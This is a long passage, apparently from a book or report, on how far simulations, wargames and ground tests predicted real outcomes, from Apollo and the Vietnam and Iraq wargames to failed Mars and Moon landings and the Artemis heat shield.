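NASA also tried out most of the mission in space before attempting a landing. Apollo 7 tested the command module in Earth orbit in October 1968. Two months later, Apollo 8 flew a command module around the Moon without a lunar module. Apollo 9 tested the lunar module in Earth orbit in March 1969, and in May the crew of Apollo 10 flew theirs to within about 15 kilometres of the Moon's surface before returning to the command module. On Apollo 11, only the powered descent, the moonwalk and the take-off were new. The descent lasted about twelve and a half minutes from engine ignition to touchdown.

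Flights also provided evidence about the simulators' accuracy that the simulators themselves could not. Woodling and colleagues describe how the first American astronauts trained for heat, noise and tumbling because NASA feared that spaceflight would impair them. The flights showed that they could work normally, so later training concentrated on operating the spacecraft. Flights also showed how much astronauts used the view from their windows, which the early simulators had barely included. Gilbert reports that engineers simulated two rendezvous manoeuvres from Gemini, Apollo's predecessor, to compare the results with the actual flights.

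Real flights also exposed mistakes in communication. On Apollo 5, an uncrewed test of the lunar module in January 1968, the computer shut the engine down after a few seconds because thrust had built up too slowly. Eyles blames a late decision to delay opening a fuel valve. The programmers could easily have set the computer to wait longer, he writes, "but nobody told us". In the Apollo Guidance Computer History Project's *Simulation and Training* (2001), other veterans remember arguments with Grumman about who had supplied the wrong number. Once engineers understood the failure, NASA decided it did not need a second uncrewed flight.

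NASA's own *What Made Apollo a Success?* credits reliable hardware, careful planning and flying of the missions, and well-trained crews, but nobody can divide the credit precisely. The earlier flights probably did more than crew training to make the spacecraft dependable, because practice cannot repair a weak heat shield or a faulty engine. Crew training mattered most in the twelve minutes of powered descent, which no earlier flight had covered. Apollo 10 could not have revealed the computer overload in those minutes because its lunar module never began that descent, when the computer had the most to do.

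Each flight also carried its own risks. In NOVA's *To the Moon; Interview with Gene Kranz, NASA Flight Director* (1998), Kranz says he thinks that if Apollo 8 had suffered the accident that later struck Apollo 13, its crew would have died because they had no lunar module to shelter in.

### Apollo 13

On 13 April 1970, two days into the flight, an oxygen tank exploded in Apollo 13's service module, which supplied the command module with power and oxygen. Jim Lovell, Fred Haise and Jack Swigert moved into the lunar module, which was designed to support two men for about two days. They lived on its supplies for most of the next four days and used its engine to get home.

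Controllers had practised some of this. In a simulation before Apollo 10, instructors made the command module's fuel cells, its main source of power, fail near the Moon. The controllers could not get the lunar module running in time, and the simulated crew died. Some people at NASA dismissed the case as unrealistic, but a group of lunar module controllers spent months writing procedures for using the module as a lifeboat. The Apollo 9 crew had also fired a lunar module's engine with the command module attached, so engineers knew the engine could push both craft.

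Nobody had simulated the whole Apollo 13 emergency because, according to the summary of the NOVA interview, NASA thought such a severe failure unlikely. Swigert later said that the crew would have called it unrealistic if an instructor had tried it. Separate accidents would have been very unlikely to disable two oxygen tanks and the fuel cells, but a single explosion did. The instructors also had a reasonable case for leaving it out, because training time was short and a crew learns little from a failure it cannot survive. The Apollo 10 simulation proved useful because some controllers refused to accept that the crew could not have survived.

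Investigators traced the explosion to heater switches that were designed for 28 volts but had received 65 at the launch site. As with the radar on Apollo 11, the parts were electrically incompatible. Instructors working from the specifications would have had no reason to inject that fault.

*Where No Man Has Gone Before* describes how, during the flight, controllers improvised procedures and astronauts tried them in simulators on the ground before Houston read them up to the crew. One of these astronauts was Ken Mattingly, whom Swigert had replaced because Mattingly had been exposed to German measles. He helped check the sequence for restarting the command module, which the crew had shut down to save its batteries for re-entry. Engineers also built an adapter from plastic bags, cardboard and tape to make the command module's square air filters work in the lunar module, and tested it in Houston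 before telling the crew how to make one.

Simulation was probably more reliable for this than for predicting the accident, because the controllers knew by then which systems had failed, and most of the equipment they still needed was working as designed. But the simulators did not reproduce the cold cabin, where water condensed on the instrument panels and might have caused short circuits when the power came back on. They also did not include the slight thrust of water vapour from the lunar module's cooling system, which kept pushing the spacecraft off course. Controllers did not know the cause at the time, but they saw the drift in their tracking data and had the crew correct it with short engine burns.

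NASA used simulation in the same way on later flights. Margaret Hamilton, who led the flight software team at MIT, recalls in the Apollo Guidance Computer History Project that when a fault appeared during one mission, Eyles tested fixes on a simulator. The first failed and the second worked, just in time to send it to Houston. Hamilton does not name the mission, but it was probably Apollo 14 in 1971. A faulty switch on its lunar module could have triggered an abort during the landing, so the crew typed in Eyles's instructions to make the computer ignore it.

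## Wargames against opponents who think, from the 1960s to today

Apollo instructors tried to surprise the astronauts with simulated failures, but a real fuel cell does not start failing in a new way because its crew has learned to handle the old one. An adaptive opponent may change its behavior in this way, because it chooses its actions based on what it sees or expects you to do. Since the early 1960s, American officials have gamed several wars before fighting or supporting them, and the results show how well a game can represent such an opponent.

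### Why an opponent is harder to simulate than a machine

Engineers can rely on an earlier test of a part because the laws of physics stay the same, but no comparable law determines how a government will respond to bombing. There are also few past cases to learn from, and they go out of date. *Revisiting RAND's Russia Wargames After the Invasion of Ukraine* (Gentile, Jackson and colleagues, 2023) compares Russia's performance in 2022 with earlier games at RAND, an American research organisation, about a Russian attack on the Baltic states. Russian forces often did well in the games. In Ukraine the real army soon had trouble with supplies, and its troops were less well trained and equipped than the researchers had expected. It had also counted on a quick Ukrainian collapse. Gentile and colleagues warn against assuming Moscow will repeat that mistake, so even this recent evidence may mislead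 the designers of the next game.

Opponents also hide what they have and what they intend. And their choices depend on what they think yours will be, which makes prediction less useful than it is against nature. A children's game called matching pennies shows why. Two players each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails, then reveal them. One player, the matcher, wins if the coins are the same, and the other wins if they differ. If the matcher shows heads with probability p and the opponent shows heads with probability q, then:

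P(match) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

If the opponent mixes evenly, so that q = ½, the chance of a match is p/2 + (1 − p)/2 = ½, whatever p is. The matcher therefore wins only half the time, even with perfect knowledge of the opponent's strategy. If the matcher mixes evenly instead, the chance of a match is again ½, whatever the opponent does, so the matcher can guarantee this result without predicting anything.

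Prediction helps against an opponent with a bias. If the opponent shows heads 70% of the time, a matcher who always shows heads will win 70% of the rounds, but only until the opponent notices and switches to tails. Knowing the coin's position is far more useful than knowing the opponent's habits, and American codebreakers had something close to that knowledge before Midway. Few real conflicts are as evenly balanced as matching pennies, and a guarantee of even odds is little comfort to someone who can play only one round.

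The economist Thomas Schelling saw a different use for games, which was that an opposing player can raise some possibilities an analyst would never think of. In a 1987 essay that Conversable Economist (2020) quotes, he grants that games also motivate people and let them try out policies they would not dare to propose. He thought ordinary analysis could, in principle, produce the same insights, but that no analyst can "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him".

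In an interview archived by the broadcaster WGBH, a participant in early crisis games recalls expecting that it would be easy to write scenarios that escalated to the brink of nuclear war. The first game was meant to show what would happen at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which controlled America's nuclear bombers. Even after many games, little had happened there. The players had surprised the designers, but people with no real cities at risk may not behave as real leaders would.

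### The SIGMA games on Vietnam

From 1962 to 1967 the Pentagon's Joint Staff ran the SIGMA games on American involvement in Vietnam. *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024) reports that each game took almost 1,000 hours of work to design and run. The players included McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, and the air force general Curtis LeMay. The Hoover Institution's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report* describes one of the 1964 games, in which three teams of about 15 people played two moves and umpires could use their judgement instead of fixed rules.

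The American teams repeatedly tried and failed to bomb North Vietnam into giving up. *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* (Kempster, 1985) describes a game that was almost certainly one of the series. General Earle Wheeler led the team playing Hanoi, which answered the bombing by sending more troops south. When play stopped, the Americans were still bombing and South Vietnam was in a worse state than ever. Players and umpires in the series also foresaw that American troops would stay for a long time and that public opinion at home would matter a great deal. The United States began sustained bombing in early 1965, and South Vietnam fell ten years later.

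John McCone, the director of the CIA, and George Ball, the under secretary of state, both recorded that the games had reduced their confidence in bombing. Other officials rejected the results. One complaint was that the games underrated air power, and Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, objected that they put human emotions above rational calculations of damage. His objection was reasonable, because the feelings of officials playing a game in a Pentagon basement are weak evidence about leaders in Hanoi. But a damage calculation could show only what the bombs would destroy, and the Americans needed to know whether the destruction would make Hanoi give up.

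Schneider and Ganz have found no evidence that the results went beyond McNamara to President Johnson. Robert Johnson, the State Department official who ran the 1964 study, thought the president had probably read them. He also admitted that his committee could not suggest any other strategy that would prevent a Communist victory. The games produced no alternative to escalation, and officials who would not accept a Communist victory told themselves they had no other choice.

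No one from Hanoi played either. The results stayed similar as the scenarios, rules and players changed, so no single player's temperament can explain them, but all the teams probably shared much of the same intelligence and many of the same assumptions. The Hoover Institution also credits the games with predicting the dates on which the Americans would start bombing and land marines at Da Nang. The forecast of Hanoi's response was more valuable than those predictions, because some of the players knew what the American government was considering and would later help make the decisions.

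### Desert Crossing

In 1999 US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, held an exercise called Desert Crossing to examine what might happen in Iraq after Saddam Hussein's removal. *Post-Saddam Iraq* (Strother, 2006) describes it as a series of wargames held in late April. The Hoover Institution describes it as a three-day seminar at the end of June, where more than 70 officials discussed a draft plan. If the Hoover description is more accurate, Desert Crossing was hardly a wargame, because no team was trying to defeat the plan.

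The participants still foresaw a good deal. They expected rival groups to compete for power, the country to split along religious and ethnic lines, and neighbours to become more aggressive. They thought even secure borders and restored order might not be enough if Iraqis saw the new government as weak or subservient to foreigners.

General Anthony Zinni, who led Central Command at the time, asked civilian departments to help plan the reconstruction, but they were not interested. Zinni, who had retired by 2003, says he called his old headquarters before the invasion to recommend Desert Crossing, and that the staff had never heard of it. General Victor Renuart has said that planners considered its conclusions and rejected them, because they called for three armoured divisions and the planners wanted only one, with lighter forces in support. Both accounts could be true of different people in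 a large headquarters. Zinni's plan had required 400,000 troops, and Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary, approved 160,000.

The violence after the invasion confirmed many of the warnings but does not prove that 400,000 troops would have prevented it. The participants had expected serious trouble even with that many troops. Their discussion also had no opposing side, so it could not test how insurgents would adapt to a larger army.

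### Millennium Challenge 2002

Millennium Challenge did have an opponent who fought back. The exercise lasted three weeks in the summer of 2002, cost $250 million, and combined 13,500 service members with 42 linked computer models. Joint Forces Command ran it to test "rapid decisive operations", a concept for defeating an enemy quickly with better information and closely coordinated attacks. The scenario was set in the Persian Gulf in 2007. Paul Van Riper, a retired marine general, played a rogue commander leading the Red forces against the American side, Blue.

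Blue sent Red demands with a deadline of 27 July. Van Riper decided that war was inevitable and struck first with a combined attack by sea, air and missile. According to the National Security Archive (2024), a research group that publishes declassified documents, Red defeated the simulated naval group in ten minutes. Blue's analysts had noticed signs of the attack, and a summary dated 15 July reported that Red seemed to be practising for near-simultaneous strikes on an important American ship. Blue had also prepared to intercept Red's phone calls, but Van Riper sent his most sensitive messages by courier and used flashing lights to guide aircraft. The controllers assumed that Red would turn to mobile and satellite phones after bombs destroyed its main network, and only a detailed briefing persuaded them otherwise.

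The controllers then put most of the fleet back into play. Van Riper gave his version in a secret report, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), which the Pentagon partly declassified in 2024. A retired naval officer who assessed the damage judged that Blue had lost several major warships. The controllers counted only four ships destroyed, none of them a major warship or a landing ship, because Blue needed the rest to continue. From 29 July the exercise director bypassed Van Riper and gave orders to Red's chief of staff. Controllers planned to switch off air defences that obstructed Blue's landings, and told Red to script the surrender of two islands because Blue lacked the strength to attack all four. Blue also fired 67 more interceptor missiles of one type than it could have owned by 2007.

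General William Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, gave his own explanation at a news conference transcribed in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). The real ships taking part had to keep to permitted lanes near the shore, and the computers moved the simulated fleet to match them. This suddenly put ships that would normally have stayed over the horizon within sight of Red's coast. Staff had also turned off some of the ships' simulated defences because the defences kept firing at civilian traffic. Controllers later forbade Red to use chemical weapons on the landing area. A real commander would have waited after such an attack, but the exercise had real transport aircraft for only 36 hours. Kernan denied that anyone had fixed the outcome.

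These accounts are mostly compatible. Kernan gives good reasons to doubt that Red could have sunk a real fleet so easily. Van Riper partly answers his objection about the defences. He reports that when the naval officer found that the model had prevented Blue from shooting down air-launched missiles, the officer removed all of those hits, which saved only one ship. Van Riper's report does not address Kernan's objection about the fleet's position.

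Restoring sunk ships, as Ugaki did in the Midway game, can be legitimate. Hanson notes that many wargame theorists let umpires change a result so that an exercise can meet its other aims, provided they record what happened and why. The restart let thousands of people continue training. But from 29 July Blue no longer faced an opponent who was free to win, so its later successes provided almost no evidence for the concept. Kernan himself put forward only two of the four main ideas as ready for the next stage of approval.

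### The 2023 Ukrainian counteroffensive

Ukrainian, American and British officers held eight major tabletop games before Ukraine's counteroffensive of June 2023. New Kontinent's *Miscalculations, divisions marked offensive planning by U.S., Ukraine*, which reproduces part of a newspaper investigation, reports that, in the best case, Ukrainian forces would reach the Sea of Azov in 60 to 90 days and cut off the Russian troops in the south. Officers of the 47th Brigade also tried out assaults in a computer program that showed how the Russians might respond, according to The Washington Post.

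According to The Washington Post's *In Ukraine, a war of incremental gains as counteroffensive stalls*, the brigade aimed to advance nearly nine miles to the village of Robotyne in the first 24 hours. The Ukrainians took Robotyne in late August, about eleven weeks later. Euromaidan Press' *Why Ukraine's counteroffensive failed* (2023) puts the advance at 20 kilometres in 100 days. Russian helicopters, drones and artillery destroyed armoured vehicles held up by dense minefields.

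The outcome is only partial evidence against the forecast. Sixty to ninety days was the best case, and American intelligence agencies put the chance of success at only 50%. The campaign also departed from the plan the Americans favoured, which was a concentrated attack in the south starting in mid-April, while the Russians were still strengthening their lines. The Ukrainians said they were not ready, waited until June and attacked in three places. Nobody can know how the American plan would have gone, although American officers were confident that a frontal armoured attack was feasible with the troops and weapons Ukraine had.

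They overestimated how quickly Ukrainian brigades could learn to fight like a Western army, especially without air power. A tabletop game may hide this problem, because a player can coordinate tanks, engineers and artillery in a sentence, while newly trained brigades have to do it under fire. ThePrint's *US hosts war planning exercises in Germany for Ukraine* reports that the top US military officer described the games the United States hosted there early in 2023 as a way for the Ukrainians to learn by working through scenarios. Games can help them learn even if the timetables are badly wrong.

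In an earlier game, played in April 2022 and reported in the Modern War Institute's *Wargaming a Long War* (2022), players correctly expected the Russian invasion to stall well short of its aims. They also thought Ukraine lacked the strength to go on the offensive and drive the Russians out. Ukraine has not driven them out, but that autumn it did go on the offensive and retook most of the Kharkiv region and the city of Kherson.

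### How accurately can role-players forecast a conflict?

Famous games are a biased sample, because people tend to remember the ones that resemble later events. Kesten Green, a researcher in New Zealand, and J. Scott Armstrong, an American forecasting specialist, measured accuracy more directly. In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, Green (2002) combined new results with Armstrong's earlier ones on six real disputes that few participants were likely to recognise. Everyone read a description of a dispute and chose the outcome from three to six possibilities. Some used only their judgement. Others, mostly students, acted out the dispute in the roles of those involved, and their group's decision counted as its forecast. Green also recruited 21 game theorists, specialists in the mathematics of strategic choice.

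| Dispute | Chance | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' protest over state support | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| Plan for two companies to cooperate on distribution | 33% | 5% | 31% | 75% |
| American football players' pay | 25% | 27% | 29% | 60% |
| Steel company's investment | 33% | 29% | 22% | 59% |
| Drug company's policy on a disputed drug | 20% | 34% | 84% | 76% |
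| Nurses' pay | 33% | 68% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | 27% | 28% | 37% | 64% |

Unaided judgement was barely better than guessing. The game theorists' lead over unaided judges came almost entirely from the drug company case. Without it, game theorists averaged 28% correct and unaided judges 27%, while role-players still averaged 61%. *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004) extended the comparison to eight conflicts, in which role-players were right 62% of the time, game theorists 31% and unaided judges 32%.

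Role-playing may work better because each player has to respond to what the others do, whereas a lone judge has to imagine every side at once. But the drug company's case does not support this explanation, because only the company's directors took part in the role-play and nobody represented its customers.

The comparison with game theory is the weakest part of the research. Green wrote to 558 game theorists, and the 21 who took part were unpaid and spent about 40 minutes on each dispute. Students who rated the game theorists' explanations found little sign of game theory in them. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, argued that the design was biased in the game theorists' favour and that role-playing's real advantage was therefore probably larger than the study showed. But Armstrong was not an independent critic, because he had supplied much of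 the role-playing data.

The results also may not apply to war. None of the six disputes was military, and a student can probably imagine a nurse's position better than an American general can imagine Hanoi's. The lists always included the real outcome, which removed the difficulty that Schelling thought most important. And 36% of the forecasts were still wrong. Repetition helped, because most of the role-playing groups reached the real decision in five of the six disputes.

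Green also describes how executives at Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, acted out how rival generators would behave in a new market. Like McNamara and LeMay, they trusted their own expectations over the game, and they ignored its result because it was so far from what they believed. The market then developed much as they had acted it out, at some cost to the company.

### Playing the same war many times

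In 2023 CSIS, the Washington institute that analysed the Caracas raid, published the results of a wargame about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which it had played 24 times under various assumptions. Taiwan lost when it fought alone, but in most plays the invasion failed, with heavy losses for the United States, Japan, Taiwan and China.

Repetition makes it less likely that one clever player or one lucky die roll produced the result. Changing the assumptions shows which of them matter, such as whether American aircraft can use bases in Japan. But the share of plays that the defenders win is not their chance of winning a real war. Suppose they win nine plays in ten with the bases and one in ten without them. If the designers run ten plays of each kind, the defenders win half. If there is an 80% chance that Japan would allow the use of its bases, however, the defenders' chance is:

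0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

If the chance is only 30%, the same calculation gives 0.34. More plays cannot reveal what Japan would decide or correct an error that every play shares, such as a wrong figure for a missile's accuracy. Because CSIS published its results, Chinese planners can read which conditions the defence depends on and try to remove them.

Schneider and Ganz compare the recent Taiwan games with SIGMA. The Taiwan games are public, so a president could hardly miss them. Yet Schneider and Ganz wrote in 2024 that the United States had not increased its stocks of munitions, which ran low in the games.

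Other researchers are moving towards repeated play. CGSR's *Toward Improved Theories of Victory in Conflicts with Nuclear-Armed Adversaries* (2026) describes a three-move game run by a research centre at the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory. The game ended with China invading Taiwan, and the teams had to manage the risk of escalation in more than one region at once. The centre plans a follow-up series of online games, which could show whether other players make similar choices, though not whether heads of government would.

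### Do wargames predict?

In a passage that Hanson quotes, Peter Perla calls wargames, exercises and analysis "useful but limited tools" and recommends using them in a continuous cycle, each for what it does best. *Why Wargaming Works*, by Perla and McGrady, argues that a successful game changes its players, who become better able to make real decisions. War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, repeats Perla's view that games exist to develop insight. Jeremy Sepinsky, a game designer quoted in Seapower (2023), says that losing a game is useful because it shows how your systems can fail.

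Some researchers treat games as experiments. They run the same game with many groups, change one condition and compare the results. If players escalate more often when they have a certain weapon, for example, and chance cannot explain the difference, the weapon probably affected their choices. To find out whether real leaders would respond the same way, researchers must also compare games with real outcomes, as Green and Armstrong did.

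Perla is right that no existing wargame can supply reliable odds for a war, but an insight from a game usually contains a prediction. The main insight of the SIGMA games, that bombing would not make Hanoi give up, was a forecast. Planners need evidence from outside the game to support such an insight, as they would for any other forecast. Some claims are easy to check, such as the lack of dry docks that worried Van Auken in 1933, but in 1964 nobody could find out how much bombing Hanoi would endure without bombing it.

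## Spacecraft that cannot be repaired: simulated landings and their failures, 1976 to 2026

A Mars landing has no enemy who can adapt to defeat the plan, but engineers cannot test the whole landing on Earth, and nobody can replace a part once the spacecraft has left. A robot also has to land without help, because it has no pilot to steer around a crater as Neil Armstrong did on Apollo 11, and its radio signals take several minutes to reach Earth.

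### How engineers prepared Curiosity's landing

NASA's rover Curiosity landed on Mars on 5 August 2012. It weighed nearly 900 kilograms, about five times as much as each of the two rovers before it. The spacecraft entered the atmosphere at 5.8 kilometres per second and had about seven minutes to stop. A heat shield slowed it first, then a parachute, then rocket engines. Finally, a hovering "sky crane", which nobody had used before, lowered the rover to the ground on cables.

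David Way explains in *Preliminary Assessment of the Mars Science Laboratory Entry, Descent, and Landing Simulation* that differences in gravity and atmosphere rule out a full test on Earth. Engineers test parts, build a computer model of each and join the models into a simulation of the whole descent. For example, they tested Curiosity's landing radar in the field and based a detailed model on the measurements. In the main simulation they used a simpler, deliberately pessimistic model because the radar had never flown at Mars. In flight, the radar detected the ground from farther away than the simpler model predicted.

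The engineers could not know the exact winds, air density or angle of entry in advance. They gave each of 682 uncertain quantities a range of possible values, had the computer pick a value for each at random, and calculated the descent that would follow. They repeated this thousands of times, a method known as Monte Carlo simulation. The spread of results showed how close the worst descents came to the spacecraft's limits, such as the 15 g of deceleration (15 times the pull of Earth's gravity) it could withstand. During the actual descent, deceleration reached 12.6 g.

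The last forecast before Curiosity's entry gave the rover a 99% chance of landing inside an ellipse 18.7 kilometres long and 6.4 kilometres wide, on a crater floor beside a mountain. It landed 2.4 kilometres from its target, closer than about three-quarters of the 8,001 simulated landings that Way used for comparison.

Thousands of runs can make a simulation look more certain than it is. Suppose that none of 8,001 simulated landings ends in a crash. If the true chance of a crash within the model is p, the chance of seeing no crashes is (1 − p)^8001. This falls to 5% when p is about 1 in 2,700, so engineers could be fairly confident that the chance of a crash is below that. But this limit applies to a real landing only if the model is right, and as with Castle Bravo, more runs cannot correct a mistake they all share.

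### What the Curiosity simulation got wrong

High in the atmosphere, Curiosity slowed sooner than in any of the simulated descents. Way estimates that drag there was about 20% greater than expected. This did little harm because the spacecraft could steer by rolling, which changed the direction of its lift. Steering let it correct errors during the descent, including those whose cause nobody knew. Mendeck and McGrew, in *Post-Flight EDL Entry Guidance Performance of the 2011 Mars Science Laboratory Mission*, trace the steering method to the Apollo command module. Earlier Mars landers could not steer, and their predicted landing areas were around 100 kilometres long.

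Just before the parachute opened, the spacecraft slowed less than expected and lost an extra 340 metres of height. The landing site was low, so the spacecraft still had plenty of height to spare.

A mistake about gravity could have been more serious. In the final seconds the sky crane was supposed to descend at 0.75 metres per second. Engineers had arranged for the software to stop using four of the six radar beams then, in case the radar locked on to the hanging rover, so it had to calculate the vertical speed partly from an assumed value for local gravity. Gravity at the site was slightly weaker than assumed, and the rover touched down about 0.1 metres per second too slowly. An equal error in the other direction could have raised the touchdown speed to the limit of 0.85 metres per second, putting heavy loads on the wheels and suspension.

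The simulation also used a simple model of gravity, although a much more detailed one was available. When engineers tried the detailed model after the landing, the slowest simulated touchdowns became 0.08 metres per second slower. They had no reason to try the detailed model earlier because they had not fully appreciated how sensitive the landing was to gravity.

### Old equipment in new conditions

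Mars Observer, a NASA spacecraft meant to orbit Mars, stopped transmitting on 21 August 1993, three days before it was due to arrive. It had just begun to pressurise its fuel tanks. According to AIP's *Final Report Issued on Mars Observer Loss*, engineers had planned to do this five days after launch. Managers postponed it in 1992 because early pressurisation had caused problems on other spacecraft. Valves intended to work for five days near Earth then had to keep the propellants apart for eleven months, at lower temperatures.

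The Mars Observer Mission Failure Investigation Board (1993) concluded that oxidiser had probably seeped through the valves during the voyage, then mixed with fuel in the tubing and reacted when pressurisation began. Malin Space Science Systems' *The Loss of Mars Observer* reports that the board thought the tubing then burst, and escaping gas and fuel set the spacecraft spinning. The spin would have interrupted its stored commands, so it never turned its transmitter back on.

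The board could not prove this. It considered about 60 possible failures and could not rule out several others, because controllers had turned off the transmitter during pressurisation, in line with their own rules. The board recommended that future spacecraft keep sending data during critical events. It also criticised NASA for relying too much on equipment and procedures from satellites with very different missions.

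In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, which uses space probes in an argument about AI, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky says that tests in a vacuum chamber would not have reproduced eleven months of leakage in zero gravity. That is true of the full conditions, but after the loss, laboratories on Earth measured how fast the oxidiser seeped and tested what happened when it met the fuel. Their results supported the board's explanation. Engineers could probably have run similar tests before launch if someone had asked what the delay would do to the valves.

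The European rocket Ariane 5 failed on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, for a similar reason. Its navigation unit and an identical backup ran nearly the same software as its predecessor, Ariane 4. One part of the software helped to align the unit before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds afterwards, which was occasionally useful on Ariane 4 but served no purpose on Ariane 5. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times faster, and a number related to that speed became too large for the software to store in its 16-bit format. The backup shut down, and the main unit followed 0.05 seconds later. The main unit then sent out diagnostic data, which the flight computer read as the rocket's position. The computer swung the engine nozzles hard over, and the rocket broke up.

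The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) explains why testing missed this. Programmers had identified seven variables that could cause such an error and protected only four, partly to limit the computer's workload. They believed the other three could not grow too large or had a wide margin. Nobody tested the navigation unit on Ariane 5's trajectory, because the project partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the unit's specification. Engineers ran many simulations of the complete flight, but with a software model in place of the real unit.

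A model replaced the real unit in the tests because the test equipment could not imitate the unit's sensors precisely enough, and because only a model could simulate certain failures. The board accepted these arguments as technically valid but thought it better to lose some precision and include the real unit. When investigators later ran the unit's software with data from the actual flight, it failed in the same way.

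### Correct readings treated as faults

Ariane's designers had prepared for a navigation computer that failed at random. An identical backup works well against that but is useless against a software error that both computers share. On two later landers, safeguards against broken hardware also did not help, or made matters worse, when the hardware was working.

The European Space Agency (ESA) sent Schiaparelli to Mars in 2016 to test a landing before a larger mission. After its parachute opened on 19 October, the lander began to swing faster than its rotation sensor could measure. While the sensor signalled that it was at its limit, the software calculated the lander's orientation as if it were turning steadily at the maximum rate, when it was actually swinging back and forth. Engineers had expected the signal to last 15 milliseconds, but it lasted much longer. By the time it ended, the software's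 estimate of the lander's orientation was wrong by about 165 degrees, almost upside down.

The radar then measured the distance to the ground correctly. The software converted distance to height by multiplying it by the cosine of the estimated tilt. For a distance of 3.7 kilometres, that gives:

3.7 × cos 165° ≈ −3.6 kilometres

Schiaparelli's software calculated that the lander was far below the surface of Mars. It detected that the radar and the other instruments disagreed, but its designers had considered only a faulty radar as the cause. Since landing was impossible without the radar, the software used the radar readings anyway and never checked the orientation estimate. It released the parachute and fired the thrusters for only three seconds. The lander fell from about 3.7 kilometres and hit the ground at roughly 150 metres per second.

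Tolker-Nielsen (2017) reports in *ExoMars 2016*, the public version of the inquiry he chaired, that ESA had also relied on Monte Carlo simulations. Their parachute model left out the rapid changes in a parachute's open area at supersonic speeds. These changes alone could have caused the swinging. In many cases in NASA's more detailed model, the sensor reached its limit. Even ESA's simulations had shown that rotation faster than 150 degrees per second was possible, but nobody had studied what would happen if the worst conditions occurred together.

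The inquiry recommended adding such worst-case analysis, because random sampling is meaningless if an important part of the model is wrong. Tolker-Nielsen adds that if the sensor's signal had lasted only 15 milliseconds, the landing would probably have succeeded and the other weaknesses would probably have gone unnoticed. A safe landing is therefore only limited evidence that a simulation is accurate, unless engineers compare the flight data with it in detail, as Way did.

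The Japanese company ispace lost its first Moon lander, Hakuto-R, on 26 April 2023. As the lander crossed the rim of a crater, the ground dropped away and its measured height jumped by about three kilometres. The software treated the jump as a sensor fault and ignored the sensor from then on. It slowed the lander to less than one metre per second when it calculated that the lander had reached the ground, but the lander was still about five kilometres up. The lander sank slowly until it ran out of fuel, then fell.

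SpaceNews quotes ispace's technology chief, Ryo Ujiie, as saying that the filter was there to make the controls "more robust against a sensor hardware failure". That was a sensible aim, since a lander that acts on every sensor reading can also crash. But ispace's *Landing Anomaly Identified for Future Mission Improvements* (2023) acknowledges that the company changed the landing site after its main design review and that its many simulations did not adequately include the terrain on the new route. Ujiie told Quartz that the lander might have succeeded at the original site, which was on a plain. This omission was easier to avoid than Schiaparelli's, because a fixed crater rim is easier to model than a supersonic parachute.

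### The update that ended Viking 1

Engineers can sometimes repair a distant spacecraft by sending it new software. NASA's Viking 1 had been working on Mars since July 1976, but by early 1982 three of its four batteries were holding much less charge. In August battery specialists recommended a new charging routine, and controllers began adding it to the lander's commands. In November, after sending one set of commands, they lost contact with the lander.

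Yudkowsky writes that the battery update overwrote the software that pointed the lander's antenna at an orbiter. However, NASA had shut down the last Viking orbiter in 1980, and the lander communicated directly with Earth. Mudgway (1983), in *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission*, explains why such an error would have ended contact, though he does not identify the error itself. One of the lander's two receivers had already failed, and the other worked only through the movable antenna. Without the pointing software, the lander could not report the mistake or receive a correction.

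By then staff were entering commands by hand, and before the commands were sent, colleagues checked that the stored bits matched the request. This verification could not catch a request that was itself wrong. Engineers tried for four months to restore contact. JPL's *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983) mentions a last hope, that the lander would start transmitting on its own on 5 May, but nobody heard from it again.

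NASA lost Mars Global Surveyor in 2006 after a similar mistake. According to Scientific American, an update wrote antenna instructions to the wrong place in memory and changed the controls for the solar panels. Months later the spacecraft turned a battery towards the Sun. Its software registered the heat as a full charge and stopped charging the battery.

### The Artemis heat shield

In 2022 NASA tested its Orion capsule before putting people in it, sending it empty around the Moon and back on Artemis I. The capsule's heat shield protects it by charring and wearing away gradually, but pieces of char broke off in more than 100 places, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *NASA’s Orion Capsule Heat Shield Wore Away in More Than 100 Places*. The flight also revealed 24 disturbances in the power system and unexpected melting in the bolts that joined the capsule to its service module, according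 to NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024).

Before Artemis I, NASA had tested the capsule's heat shield material extensively on the ground, but at much higher heating rates than it met in flight. The strong heating in those tests produced a porous char that let gas escape. In flight, the capsule dipped into the atmosphere, rose out of it and came back in. Between the dips, the milder heating kept producing gas but formed porous char more slowly, so pressure built up and cracked the material. Engineers often test a part under harsher conditions than they expect, to be safe, but this works only if the harsher conditions cause the same kind of failure.

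After the flight, engineers reproduced the cracking in a test chamber and ran 121 tests. They also found that the few patches of the shield that had been porous from the start had not cracked, which was strong evidence for their explanation. An independent team agreed on the cause. NASA said that a crew aboard Artemis I would have been safe, and decided to fly four astronauts on Artemis II with the shield it already had but change its re-entry path. Starlust's *Artemis II heat shield vs Artemis I* reports that NASA shortened the distance flown during re-entry from about 2,300 nautical miles to about 1,700 to make re-entry quicker.

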